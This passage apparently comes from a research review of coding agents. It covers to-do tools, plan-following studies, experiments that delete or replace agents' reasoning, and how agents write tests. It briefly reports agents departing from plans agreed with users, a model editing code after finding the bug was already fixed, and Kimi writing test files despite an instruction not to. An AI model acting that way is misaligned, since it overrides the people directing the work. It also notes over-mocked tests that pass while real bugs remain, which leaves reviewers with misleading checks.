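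The harness gave both models the folder, so the useful comparison is between what they wrote in it. Recording every conversation looks like a habit, while keeping lessons that affect later play looks more like a means to an end. The badges are weak evidence that the notes helped, since Opus 4.6 is also a better player in other ways. Better evidence comes from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, where giving the same model, Sonnet 4.5, a memory folder raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 67.2%. Neither result involves desktop office work, where it is still unclear how often agents keep notes without being asked.

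### Developers take the lists away

In August 2026, Anthropic removed the to-do tools from Claude Code's default set for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026) covered the change on August 15 and explained how to reverse it with a setting. Anthropic's current documentation lists the tools as available by default only on Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models, because newer ones "track multi-step work without a written todo list". Anthropic recommends turning them back on only if an application reads the tool calls, for example to display progress.

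This was part of a larger reduction. In July, Shihipar and Cat Wu had said in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) that the team cut its standing instructions by 80% for its newest models but kept the full version for older ones. One of the instructions the team revised told Claude always to verify changes to a user interface. Wu pointed out that this makes little sense when a user wants a quick change to a piece of text. The new wording leaves more to the model's judgment, so a check by one of these models is better evidence about the model than it would be under the old instruction.

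OpenAI made a similar change to Codex about two weeks later. It turned the planning tool off by default on August 31, according to *The `update_plan` Tool Goes Opt-In*. The article attributes the change to how developers were using Codex, rather than to models no longer needing lists. Developers were connecting Codex to task trackers such as Linear and Jira, and the model would update its own plan, the external tracker or both, until the two disagreed. In automated runs, nobody was reading the plan. A team that turns `update_plan` off because it uses Linear still has a written plan there. The article recommends keeping the tool for long interactive sessions without an external tracker, because it still helps the agent keep track of its progress in those sessions.

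### Deciding how much to do

Removing one part of a harness at a time is a better way to learn what a plan contributes. A developer at Anthropic did this with a system of three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator built the features one by one in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tested the result. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as done.

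The developer first used Opus 4.5 and asked for a program for making retro video games. The planner produced a specification with 16 features spread over ten sprints, and the finished program could run a playable game. A single agent given the same request made a program that looked plausible, but the game characters didn't respond to the controls. The full system cost more than 20 times as much. It also added every part at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement was due to the plan.

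After Opus 4.6 came out, the developer removed the sprints. The generator then built a music production program, working coherently for more than two hours without anyone dividing up the job. The developer moved the evaluator to the end of the build, where it still found missing features. The developer kept the planner because without it, the generator started coding straight from the short request and made an application with fewer features.

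Keeping track of work is thus a separate problem from deciding how much work to do, and Opus 4.6 apparently needed less help with keeping track. The evidence is one developer's informal judgment of a few projects, and the model changed at the same time as the harness.

The developer had told the planner to be ambitious about scope, so the longer feature list may be due as much to that instruction as to planning. Giving the generator the same instruction without a planner would separate the two effects.

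More planning isn't always better. The developer kept the planner away from technical details because an early mistake would spread to everything built on it. Wilson saw this happen in the earlier harness, where a first session could list hundreds of features and commit later sessions to its bad design decisions. A plan with gaps lets the agent make design decisions when it knows more. Bratman's traveler, who doesn't choose between the cab and the bus in advance, benefits largely for the same reason.

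### What a missing list shows

New Claude Code sessions have no to-do list because Anthropic removed the tool for writing one, not because the model decided against it. Anthropic expects the work to go well without the list, and there are several possible reasons why.

Perhaps models never needed the list. Shihipar's account is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive. It shows that early models lost track of their work, but they did so even with a list, so it doesn't show how much the list helped. A test would be to run an old model and a new one on the same long tasks, with and without the tool, and count the requirements they forget. If the old model forgets no more without the list, models never needed it. If only the old model gets worse without it, old models needed the list and new ones don't.

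Even then, the planning may happen in text rather than inside the model, because models often write out their reasoning between tool calls. An agent without a to-do tool can write a sentence such as "I still have to try other invoice counts", which serves the same purpose as item 4 on the invoice agent's list. Researchers could check by searching trajectories for such sentences, or by removing them from the prompt and seeing whether the agent starts to skip steps.

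A model might also work out each next step only when it gets there, from the user's request and the work so far. The coding model that Sen Sharma and colleagues studied did something like this on short tasks. On a long task, such a model would appear to be following an internal plan, but it would do badly if the request didn't spell out the steps and it had to discover them along the way. A model that had formed a plan should do better on that kind of task.

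All of these possibilities depend on the earlier text still being in the prompt. A model that starts with an empty prompt, however capable, cannot use a plan that an earlier session never wrote down. There is therefore reason to expect notes and commits to outlast to-do lists, and so far they have. Prabaker and Wilson dropped the sprints and fresh sessions from their simplified harness but kept the shared files. They warn that automatic summaries of a long history lose information and can drift.

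Models have become better at choosing what to write down. On BrowseComp, another web research test, Anthropic let models summarize their own history when it grew too long. Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how large an allowance it had for this, while Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84% with the same setup. Some of that gain must come from better searching, but a model that chose its notes badly would have had little information to guide its search after the first summary.

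## Whether agents follow the plans they are given or declare

If an agent writes "reproduce the missing rows" and then goes straight to editing the code without good reason, that line was hardly a subgoal. Two large studies from 2026 measured how closely agents followed their plans, one with plans that researchers supplied and one with plans that models wrote themselves, and agents often departed from both. A few smaller experiments test more directly whether an agent's text affects what it does, by deleting or replacing the text partway through a task.

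### Scoring a trajectory against a plan

Liu and colleagues tested four models in SWE-agent, a harness whose standing instructions contain a four-phase plan of navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. They collected 21,120 trajectories on bug reports from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Because the researchers supplied every plan, the study measures how well agents follow instructions about procedure, which may differ from how well they follow their own plans.

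A program labels each action with a phase. Opening files counts as navigation, and editing the application's code counts as a patch. A new test counts as reproduction if the agent writes it before the first edit and as validation if it comes afterwards. Running the project's existing tests falls outside the standard plan. Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, then compare the labels with the plan:

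- **Phase coverage** is the share of planned phases that occur at least once.
- **Order compliance** uses the step at which each planned phase first occurs. With these step numbers listed in the plan's order, it is the length of the longest increasing sequence among them (skipping numbers is allowed), divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Phase fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases that the agent either planned or performed. It falls when the agent does kinds of work that the plan doesn't include.

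The overall score, plan compliance, is the geometric mean of the three, which is the cube root of their product.

In one failed trajectory, the agent started writing a reproduction test before it had looked at the code. The plan called for navigation, reproduction, patch and validation, in that order, but these phases first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. All four phases occurred, so coverage is 1. If no step fell outside the plan, fidelity is also 1, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the three measures, about 0.91.

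Another agent navigated, patched and submitted. Because only two of the four phases appear in its sequence, its coverage and order compliance are both 0.5, and its overall score is 0.63. Skipping a phase therefore lowers the overall score through both measures. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and an overall score of 0.93. This is barely higher than the score of the agent that started in the wrong place, although running the existing tests was a good idea for the invoice agent and usually is. Liu and colleagues advise against trying to maximize compliance.

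### Eight versions of one plan

The eight settings were the standard plan, no plan, two plans with a phase removed, two with a phase added, one with the phases reordered, and the standard plan repeated every five steps. The models differed a lot even in the first two settings.

| Model | With the standard plan | With no plan |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | Nearly always performs the four phases in order, and adds others | Mostly the same four phases; success drops slightly |
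| GPT-5 mini | Usually skips reproduction on easy bugs; also runs existing tests | Parts of the standard plan, often without reproduction; success drops slightly |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rarely leaves the plan, but often omits phases or changes their order | Mostly navigation, then patch; success drops more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Complies least | Mostly navigation, then patch; success drops most |

Devstral-small appears to follow its plan carefully, but it does much the same when it is given no plan. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models fall back on workflows learned in training. A high compliance score may therefore mean only that the harness developer's plan matches the way the model already learned to fix bugs.

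The supplied plan did have some influence, most clearly when it omitted a phase. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that omitted only the reproduction phase. Overall, an incomplete plan lowered success rates more than having no plan did. GPT-5 mini did much worse when the plan omitted validation, since it relies on that phase to catch its faulty patches.

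When the plan put the patch before the reproduction test, Devstral-small wrote the test first anyway. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring an effective workflow to a prescribed order. They may be right, but a model that had memorized the usual order would also write the test first.

GPT-5 mini is a better candidate for a model that reproduces bugs as a subgoal. On easy problems it often went straight from navigating the code to writing the patch, and it reproduced the bug more often on hard ones. Weighing whether a test is worth running would produce this pattern. But reports of easy bugs also tend to contain everything needed to find the fault, so the model could be responding to how a report looks rather than to how risky the repair is. Telling these explanations apart would require reports that look alike but describe bugs of different difficulty.

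*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) reports a related result for a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on bugs that had already been fixed. Given only the bug report, the model tried to reproduce the problem before editing in 42.5% of runs. This rose to 70.0% when the prompt told it to reproduce the problem, and to 81.5% when the prompt told it to either fix the issue or abstain. Checking whether a bug still exists is more useful when leaving the code alone might be the right answer, so here too the behavior seems to depend on its purpose. But the model sometimes edited the code even after detecting that the bug was gone. It detected this about equally often with the reproduction prompt (79.5%) and the fix-or-abstain prompt (81.0%), yet correctly left the code alone in 65.5% of runs with the first and 80.5% with the second.

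Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for all four models in Liu and colleagues' study, but compliance rose only for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed about the same for the others. The reminders apparently helped in a way that the compliance score doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues say the reminders kept agents from drifting into irrelevant work, such as exploring unrelated folders. Order compliance depends only on when each phase first occurs, so an agent that drifts in the middle of navigation can get the same score as one that doesn't.

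The four models here date from 2025 or earlier, and the Claude Code team found that reminders had begun to hinder later Claude models. DeepSeek-R1's results need particular caution because it produced malformed tool calls on 349 of the 497 tasks when the plan left out reproduction, and on 413 when the plan gained a closing summary. Much of its decline in those settings has little to do with planning.

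On SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. The DeepSeek models kept alternating between navigation and patching and often never reached validation. This comparison covers only 31 tasks, because Liu and colleagues kept only those that at least one model could solve with the standard plan.

### Plans the models wrote themselves

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write their own plans for tasks from SWE-bench Verified, two web-browsing benchmarks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. Each model first chose whether its plan would be a fixed list of steps, a list to revise along the way, a hierarchy of subgoals or a set of alternative routes. It then wrote the plan, which went into the prompt of an ordinary agent loop. Nothing in the loop forced the agent to use the plan.

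A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order. Extra actions were allowed. An agent that planned to take a mug from the countertop, clean it and put it in the coffee machine could look on two countertops before finding the mug and still keep its plan. These are the percentages of trajectories that kept the declared structure:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
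|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 23.7 | 21.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 23.5 | 12.1 |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 42.2 | 61.4 |

Oota and colleagues give a range of 22–45% for the first three benchmarks, which is right except for Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench. For WebArena, their text gives 65.6–69.1% and attributes this high result to short plans of three to four steps, but their table gives 42.2–67.9% and average plans of five to seven steps. If the table is correct, plan length can't explain why agents kept their plans so much more often on WebArena than on Mind2Web, because the Mind2Web plans were no longer than the WebArena ones. Even among plans of four or five steps, the agents kept 59–69% on WebArena and 25–39% on Mind2Web.

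Within each benchmark, the models kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. Some decline is inevitable, because a plan counts as not kept if the agent drops even one step. DeepSeek kept 37% of plans with four or five steps. If its chance of dropping each step were the same whatever the plan's length, it would keep about 24% of plans with six or seven, close to the 21% it did keep. Gemma fell from 50% to 5%, where the same assumption predicts about 36%.

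Part of the reason may be that Gemma's long plans were of a different kind. On ALFWorld, its revisable lists averaged 4.3 steps and it kept 49.4% of them, while its hierarchies averaged ten steps and it kept 0.8% of them.

The measure is also much stricter than Liu and colleagues' score. An agent that skips one step of a ten-step plan fails here, but would get about 0.93 on their scale if it did everything else as planned. People also don't agree very well on what counts as following a plan. Two annotators who judged 100 ALFWorld trajectories reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The program's agreement with each annotator was about the same (0.31 and 0.34). I would trust the broad finding that agents often depart from their declared plans, but not put much weight on differences of a few percentage points.

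### Revision, forgetting or formality

An agent might leave its plan because it learned something that made the plan a worse choice. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives a simple mathematical model of when this is sensible. In the model, an agent should patch a plan after minor damage, make a new one when the damage passes a threshold, and give up when even a new plan would not be worth pursuing. The damage depends on how the steps are connected. If they are independent, a failed step affects only itself. But in a ten-step plan where each step relies on the one before, a single failure puts an average of 5.5 steps in doubt, counting the failed one, so agents should often have good reason to change long plans.

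Tewari also shows that if making a new plan takes no effort, the only reason to keep an old one is that others depend on it. Bratman's other reason for keeping a plan, that it saves deliberation, is weaker for a language-model agent than for a person, because the agent generates a new decision at every step anyway. In Oota and colleagues' experiment, nobody depended on the agent to do what it had declared.

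Users may have approved a plan and want the agent to stick to it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 6,623 reports from Reddit posts of agents mishandling delegated work. In 763 of them (11.5%), the agent had left the expected course, such as a plan agreed with the user. People post about what annoys them, so the percentage doesn't measure how often agents do this. Still, the reports show that a revision can be reasonable for the task and yet be a failure for the person who requested the work.

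If agents mostly had good reason to depart from their plans, preventing them from doing so should make them less successful. Oota and colleagues also built harnesses that enforce a plan. On WebArena, DeepSeek solved 37.2% of tasks when it had to follow a fixed plan without replanning, and 47.2% when it could depart from the plan. On ALFWorld, the success rate was higher with the fixed plan (55.6%) than without enforcement (48.0%). A third harness, which took the agent through a hierarchy of subgoals one by one, reached 84.0% on ALFWorld. The harnesses differ in more than strictness, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that departing from the plan was often sensible on WebArena's websites and often a mistake in ALFWorld's simulated house.

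Forgetting is less likely to explain these results. Oota and colleagues limited agents to 24 actions in the environment, so the plan was never hundreds of steps back. An agent can still fail to use fairly recent text, and reminders helped agents in Liu and colleagues' study, which suggests that this happens. But a reminder could help an agent that had never paid much attention to the plan as well as one that had lost track of it.

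The plans may have been partly a formality, which the models wrote because the harness required them, and some of the evidence fits this rather well. Adding a plan to the same loop raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark and lowered it in the other six, always by less than five percentage points. The models also showed no reliable sign of fitting the kind of plan to the task. When Oota and colleagues shuffled each model's choices of plan type among the tasks, the expected success rate was about the same. Gemma chose a hierarchy for more than three quarters of the Mind2Web tasks. On ALFWorld, another model's ratings of plan quality had almost no correlation with whether the agent succeeded.

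Both studies covered only plans that a harness required. A model may make more use of a plan it chose to write because it expected to need one, but neither study tested this.

### Taking the text away

Compliance alone can't show whether a plan guides an agent, because an agent can match a plan it is ignoring, as Devstral-small's results without a plan suggest, or depart from one it consulted carefully. Changing the plan's text while keeping everything else the same gives better evidence.

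In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B for a step-by-step plan shortly after it started an ALFWorld task. They replayed the same trajectory without the request and the plan, and compared the model's internal activity in the two versions just before each action. The average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, on a scale where 0 means the activity points in the same direction. A smaller Llama model showed a similar fall.

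This could happen without the agent forgetting its plan. Once the agent has written "go to the fridge" and gone there, the shared history already shows much of what it intended, so deleting the original plan removes less information. Mehta and Datta also point out that the two versions differ in length and in the position of every later word, and that they had no control with a shuffled or irrelevant plan. In Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before acting, the difference grew over time.

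In a separate test, Mehta and Datta measured how often Llama-3.1-70B completed ALFWorld runs. It completed 56.7% with its full history, but only 22.0% when the harness kept just the standing instructions and the four most recent messages. Keeping the plan as well did not improve the result (20.7%). A plan alone is apparently a poor substitute for a record of what has happened, perhaps because the task involves remembering which cupboards are empty.

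Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, ran a similar experiment on a much newer model, Kimi K3. Another model marked text in the agent's earlier reasoning that looked unnecessary, including repeated statements of the same plan. The researchers had Kimi generate its next action 16 times with and without the marked text, and checked whether the distribution of actions changed. On SWE-bench, the distribution changed significantly in 3.0% of turns, below the roughly 5% expected by chance at the threshold they used. Pooling all the turns, however, revealed a very small effect. Solve rates stayed the same.

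When Zeng and colleagues deleted all of Kimi's earlier reasoning, its next action changed in 25.0% of turns. The earlier reasoning therefore did affect what Kimi did, but the repetitions hardly mattered. They did not separate plans from other kinds of repeated text, and a first statement of a plan would not count as repetition. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of general tool use, deleting the marked text after the first turn lowered the solve rate from 75.3% to 65.6%, so text that looks redundant at the start of a task may still help the agent complete it.

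*Thought Anchors* (2025) found some evidence that sentences setting out a plan affect a model's answer more than sentences that carry out a calculation or recall a fact. It measured each sentence's effect by having models regenerate their reasoning from different points. The models were solving problems in a single stretch of reasoning, though, without tools or new observations, whereas an agent's environment can correct or distract it at every step.

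Replacing text is a stronger test than deleting it, because a model may be able to work out a deleted plan again. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) replaced a model's reasons for single actions in ALFWorld with a plausible but wrong argument for one of two possible actions. The model followed the argument in 81.75% of cases before further training on ALFWorld and in 28.25% after it. Training can therefore change how strongly written reasoning controls an agent, and less control isn't necessarily worse. The trained model still chose correctly 80.75% of the time with no written reasoning, compared with 86.50% when it could reason freely.

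In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an agent, gpt-oss-20b, collect a key and reach a goal in a small grid. When they gave it the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision and forced it to act, it tended to choose the action supported by that reasoning, which shows that the reasoning text can cause the behavior.

Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the reasoning at many points to see which action the model would choose. Its preference typically settled about halfway through. Where the model stated its decision, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence such as "I will go left" was therefore mostly a report of a choice that earlier text had already fixed. The same could be true of a line in a plan. An agent might write "test other invoice counts" because everything before it already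 made that the likely next step. Deleting the line would then change very little, even though it accurately describes what the agent is about to do.

None of these experiments changes just one item in a plan that an agent wrote for itself during a long task. A researcher could do this with the invoice agent by stopping the run after the first fix and changing "Test other invoice counts" to "Test invoices with long customer names". If the agent then tests long names and submits the patch with the blank row still in the file, the list was guiding its work. If it tests 200 invoices anyway, the item described an intention the agent had formed from something else.

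## What agent-written tests contribute

An agent can learn something new by running a test, whereas a plan mostly restates what it already knows. The invoice agent's scripts reproduced the bug, confirmed the fix and revealed a blank row that the agent hadn't expected. If the agent had left them in the project, they might also have reassured a reviewer that somebody had checked the export. But a test can reassure a reviewer without improving the fix, so the number of tests an agent writes is a poor measure of how much they help.

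### How often six models write tests

Chen and colleagues studied 5,000 trajectories on the 500 bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 3,000 came from six models that each attempted every task once in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that provides only a command line and leaves testing largely to the model.

| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks with new test files | Assertions per task | Printed values per task |
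|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

The last two columns are averages over solved tasks with test files. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 12 tasks, too few to compare.

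The three models that solved the fewest tasks wrote test files most often, while GPT-5.2 wrote almost none and came within 2.6 percentage points of Opus 4.5's success rate. Comparing solved and unsolved tasks within each model, which removes differences in ability between models, also shows little connection between writing tests and success. Opus 4.5 wrote test files on 84.9% of the tasks it solved and 79.7% of those it didn't. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the figures were 97.5% and 97.8%.

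Across the six models, agents that had written test files ran them more often on tasks they failed to solve, an average of 6.45 times compared with 4.82 on solved tasks. This could be because agents tested more when a patch looked doubtful, or because they reran their tests after every edit and harder bugs took more edits.

Larger comparisons have the same difficulty. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) analyzed 64,380 trajectories from 126 combinations of model and harness. Only 86 combinations had enough variation to measure the association between running a test after an edit and success. The association was positive in 50 of them and negative in 33, and it averaged 0.017 on a scale from −1 to 1. A developer who noticed that successful agents test their edits in one harness could find the opposite in another.

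The difference between Claude and GPT models seems to persist in newer versions. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) describes one task in an astronomy project that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each attempted five times. Opus 5 averaged 69.8 actions, including 9.2 formal test runs, and Sol averaged 20.2 actions and 3.6 test runs. In the runs the paper quotes, Opus 5 ran the relevant tests and the full test suite after its last edit and checked the state of the project, while Sol stopped as soon as one targeted test passed.

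### Why agents print more than they assert

The test files that Chen and colleagues collected from five of the models contain 44,196 statements that print a value from the running program and 8,796 assertions, a ratio of about five to one. Between 70% and 78% of the prints displayed concrete values, such as the result of a function or a field of an object. Prints outnumber assertions partly because an agent must know the right answer before it can write an assertion. More than half of each model's assertions checked for one exact value. An agent that is still investigating a bug often doesn't know that value, so it runs the program to find it.

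The agent also reads the output itself, seconds later. Developers write assertions so that a machine can run the tests unattended for years and raise an alarm when something breaks, which a throwaway script doesn't need to do. A printed value can also be a better clue than a bare failure message, which shows only that something is wrong. If the script prints 200, for example, the export may have stopped at a multiple of 100.

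There is some evidence that running a test can help even when the test itself is faulty. In *SWE-Doctor*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an agent that runs its reproduction tests in a debugger and records where the program failed and what values it was using. Removing this stage lowered success mainly on bugs for which the agent had written a test that would still fail after the correct repair. The pass-or-fail result was useless for those bugs, but the debugger's record still helped the agent find the fault.

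The disadvantage of printing is that the model has to judge the output each time. A script that prints the wrong number still finishes normally, so no error alerts an agent that misreads the result. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes guidance for agents to use assertions instead of inspecting printed output, and to prefer the project's existing tests to their own scripts. This guidance makes sense for confirming a fix, but less so when the agent doesn't yet know what the program does.

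Imitation could also explain much of the printing, since programmers debug with print statements too. Stating the expected output in the bug report would help test this. If agents print because they don't know the correct output, they should then write more assertions.

### Asking for more tests, or fewer

For the remaining 2,000 trajectories, Chen and colleagues changed the prompt. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to write any new test files or scripts.

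| Model | Share of tasks that changed | Tasks solved, of 500 | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% gained test files | 359 → 359 | +9.0% | +19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.8% gained test files | 371 → 366 | −3.7% | −1.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 68.0% lost test files | 317 → 304 | −49.0% | −43.1% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 74.6% lost test files | 300 → 291 | −32.9% | −14.0% |

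None of the differences in solved tasks is statistically significant. The changes in token use are significant for every model except Gemini 3 Pro.

With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 27 that it had previously solved, so its total didn't change. Some of these differences may be due to the tests, but a second attempt with the original prompt would also have changed some results. Chen and colleagues ran each prompt only once per task, so the effect of the tests can't be separated from the variation between runs.

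The tests may have helped even where the result isn't significant. For Kimi, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. DeepSeek solved nine fewer tasks overall, but on the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28, a net loss of 21. Its results on the other tasks improved slightly. The larger loss on those 373 tasks is a reason not to conclude that DeepSeek's tests were worthless, although grouping tasks by how the agent responded to the prompt can mislead, because the prompt may have affected different kinds of tasks differently.

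The amount of computation the tests use is much clearer. Without them, Kimi made 30 model calls per task instead of 47 and used about half as many input tokens. If its usual testing was responsible for the 13 extra solutions, each took about 12.6 million input tokens. That may be justified if a faulty repair would delete customers' data, but not for a cosmetic bug.

### Whether the testing is a habit

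In the prompt experiment, the agents that stopped writing test files were only following an instruction. The repair and the tests were worth as much as before, so the experiment is not a devaluation test, though it somewhat resembles one.

Chen and colleagues' counts show that Kimi, when told not to write tests, still wrote test files on 148 of the 488 tasks (30%) where it had done so under the original prompt. Under that prompt, it had solved 53% of these 148 tasks, compared with 68% of the tasks where it stopped writing tests. So Kimi tended to ignore the ban when bugs were harder and a test was more likely to catch something. It may have been weighing the value of a test, or it may have had a habit of writing tests that had more chances to reappear in a longer trajectory. DeepSeek ignored the ban on only 69 of 442 tasks, and these were barely harder than the rest.

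The small effect on success is weaker evidence of habit if the agents kept checking their work in other ways. The study counts test files, so an agent could obey the prompt and still type the same check into the command line or run the project's own tests. Kimi made about a third fewer calls, which suggests that it didn't replace every missing test, but it may have kept the checks that mattered most.

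*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, 2026) compares 3,000 attempts at 200 SWE-bench tasks by Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode under four sets of rules, one of which forbids running any code. When allowed to run code, agents ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task. The commercial agents' success rates with execution forbidden and with no restrictions differed by only 1.25 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

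So strong agents can apparently fix most of these bugs just by reading the code. Lin concludes that they run code indiscriminately, because they tested on every task but benefited mainly on some. This fits a habit fairly well, but it also fits an agent that can't tell which tasks will need a test. Testing everything may be sensible for such an agent if tests use few resources, though Kimi's used many. Weaker models may gain more from checking their work. In Liu and colleagues' study, GPT-5 mini's success fell sharply when the plan left out validation.

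### Harder tasks

Tests can't contribute much if the agent already knows the repair. The bugs in SWE-bench come from public projects, and a model may have seen their repairs during training. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits of the original benchmark in which many solved tasks had leaked solutions or grading tests too weak to reject a wrong patch. Developers checked the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by hand, but their review can't remove a published repair from a model's training data. An agent that remembers the repair has a low p in the earlier formula and should rarely need a test.

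*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that agent-written tests helped less on the harder of two benchmarks, contrary to the expectation that tests matter more on harder tasks. One agent wrote a test from the bug report, and a second agent repaired the code, revising it up to five times if the test failed. With GPT-5.6 Sol in both roles, the test raised success from 81.5% to 85.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 61.6% to 62.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

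The agent still had room to improve on SWE-bench Pro, so a ceiling doesn't explain the smaller gain from its own tests there. When Tao and colleagues gave it feedback from the hidden tests that check the repair, its success rose by 11.8 percentage points on Pro, compared with 8.2 on SWE-bench Verified. The agent-written tests therefore provided about half of this possible gain on Verified, the easier benchmark, but only 6% on Pro. More patches were wrong on Pro (p was higher), but the agent's test was much less likely to catch the error and lead to a repair, so q was probably lower.

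Tao and colleagues suggest that harder bugs have more parts. On SWE-bench Pro, an average of 14 hidden test cases check the repair itself, compared with three on SWE-bench Verified, while each agent-written test focused on one behavior. This explanation is plausible but not established, because the benchmarks also differ in other ways. Test quality does matter, because tests from a much weaker model lowered the success rate. The experiment used a separate agent to write the tests, so it doesn't measure the effect of scripts that an agent writes for itself halfway through a repair.

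Guo and colleagues also found that one good test did little to increase the number of tasks an agent solved. mini-SWE-agent with GPT-5.4 solved 74 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When they replaced its own reproduction step with each of three specialized test generators in turn, it solved 71, 71 and 73. Even on tasks where a generator's test was valid, meaning it failed before the correct repair and passed after it, the number solved changed by between −1 and +2.

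Their own system, SWE-Doctor, writes separate tests for the different requirements in a bug report and combines them with the debugger's records and a completeness check before submission. Across five models, it beat two ordinary agents by an average of 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points on SWE-bench Pro. Tests can therefore help a good deal on harder tasks when they cover the whole problem and the agent uses more than whether they pass or fail. An agent whose usual testing doesn't help on such a task may be testing badly.

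### Tests that stay in the project

Most of the scripts discussed so far disappear when the task ends, but agents also add permanent tests that developers will have to maintain. These tests may rely too much on mocks, which are stand-ins for real components. To test the invoice export, an agent might replace the database with a mock that returns prepared invoices. This makes the test fast and repeatable, but if the mock returns all 250 invoices on one page, the test will pass even though the real export still loses the last 50.

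In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Agents changed test files in 23% of their commits, compared with 13% for non-agents. When agents changed tests, they added mocks 36% of the time, compared with 26% for non-agents.

The difference is smaller within individual projects. In projects with at least 50 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 36% for agents and 28% for others, which Hora and Robbes classify as a small effect. In projects with fewer agent commits, the shares were 27% and 24%, and the effect was negligible. So part of the overall gap seems to come from which projects use agents.

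*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) centers on such within-project comparisons. It covers 114,134 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that 391 Java projects accepted between January 2025 and April 2026, of which 18,375 contained traces of agent use. Before adjustment, the share of pull requests that changed test code was about 60% both with and without an agent. After adjusting for the project and the size of the change, the estimates were 55.0% with an agent and 45.8% without. The unadjusted figures hid this difference because agents were more common in projects that tested less.

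The new tests looked much like those developers write. Among tests of the same length with at least one assertion, those from pull requests with agents averaged 2.39 assertions and those from other pull requests averaged 2.36. Milanese and colleagues found no difference in how often the tests created mocks, although the estimate was imprecise. Only 6.4% of the agents' tests lacked an explicit check, compared with 10.6% of the others, although some tests without one may do their checking in a separate helper function.

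These permanent tests are very different from the temporary scripts full of print statements. The comparison isn't controlled, because the two studies cover different models and programming languages, and the Java developers had reviewed the tests before accepting them. But it suggests that agents write one kind of test for themselves and another for the project. An agent could be responding to the fact that other people will rely on a permanent test, or it could be imitating the tests already in the folder.

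Agents also do less to maintain existing tests. Compared with other pull requests of the same size in the same project, those with agents were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a test, but 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing one and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. Changing an old test requires working out what it was for, so it is less self-contained than adding a new one.

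Milanese and colleagues also cite a benchmark study by Shang and colleagues (2026), in which coding agents could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behavior. A failing test adds an error message to the agent's prompt, while an outdated test that passes does not. Much of the agents' test maintenance may therefore be a response to error messages rather than an attempt to keep the test suite useful.

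### Agents as judges of their own work

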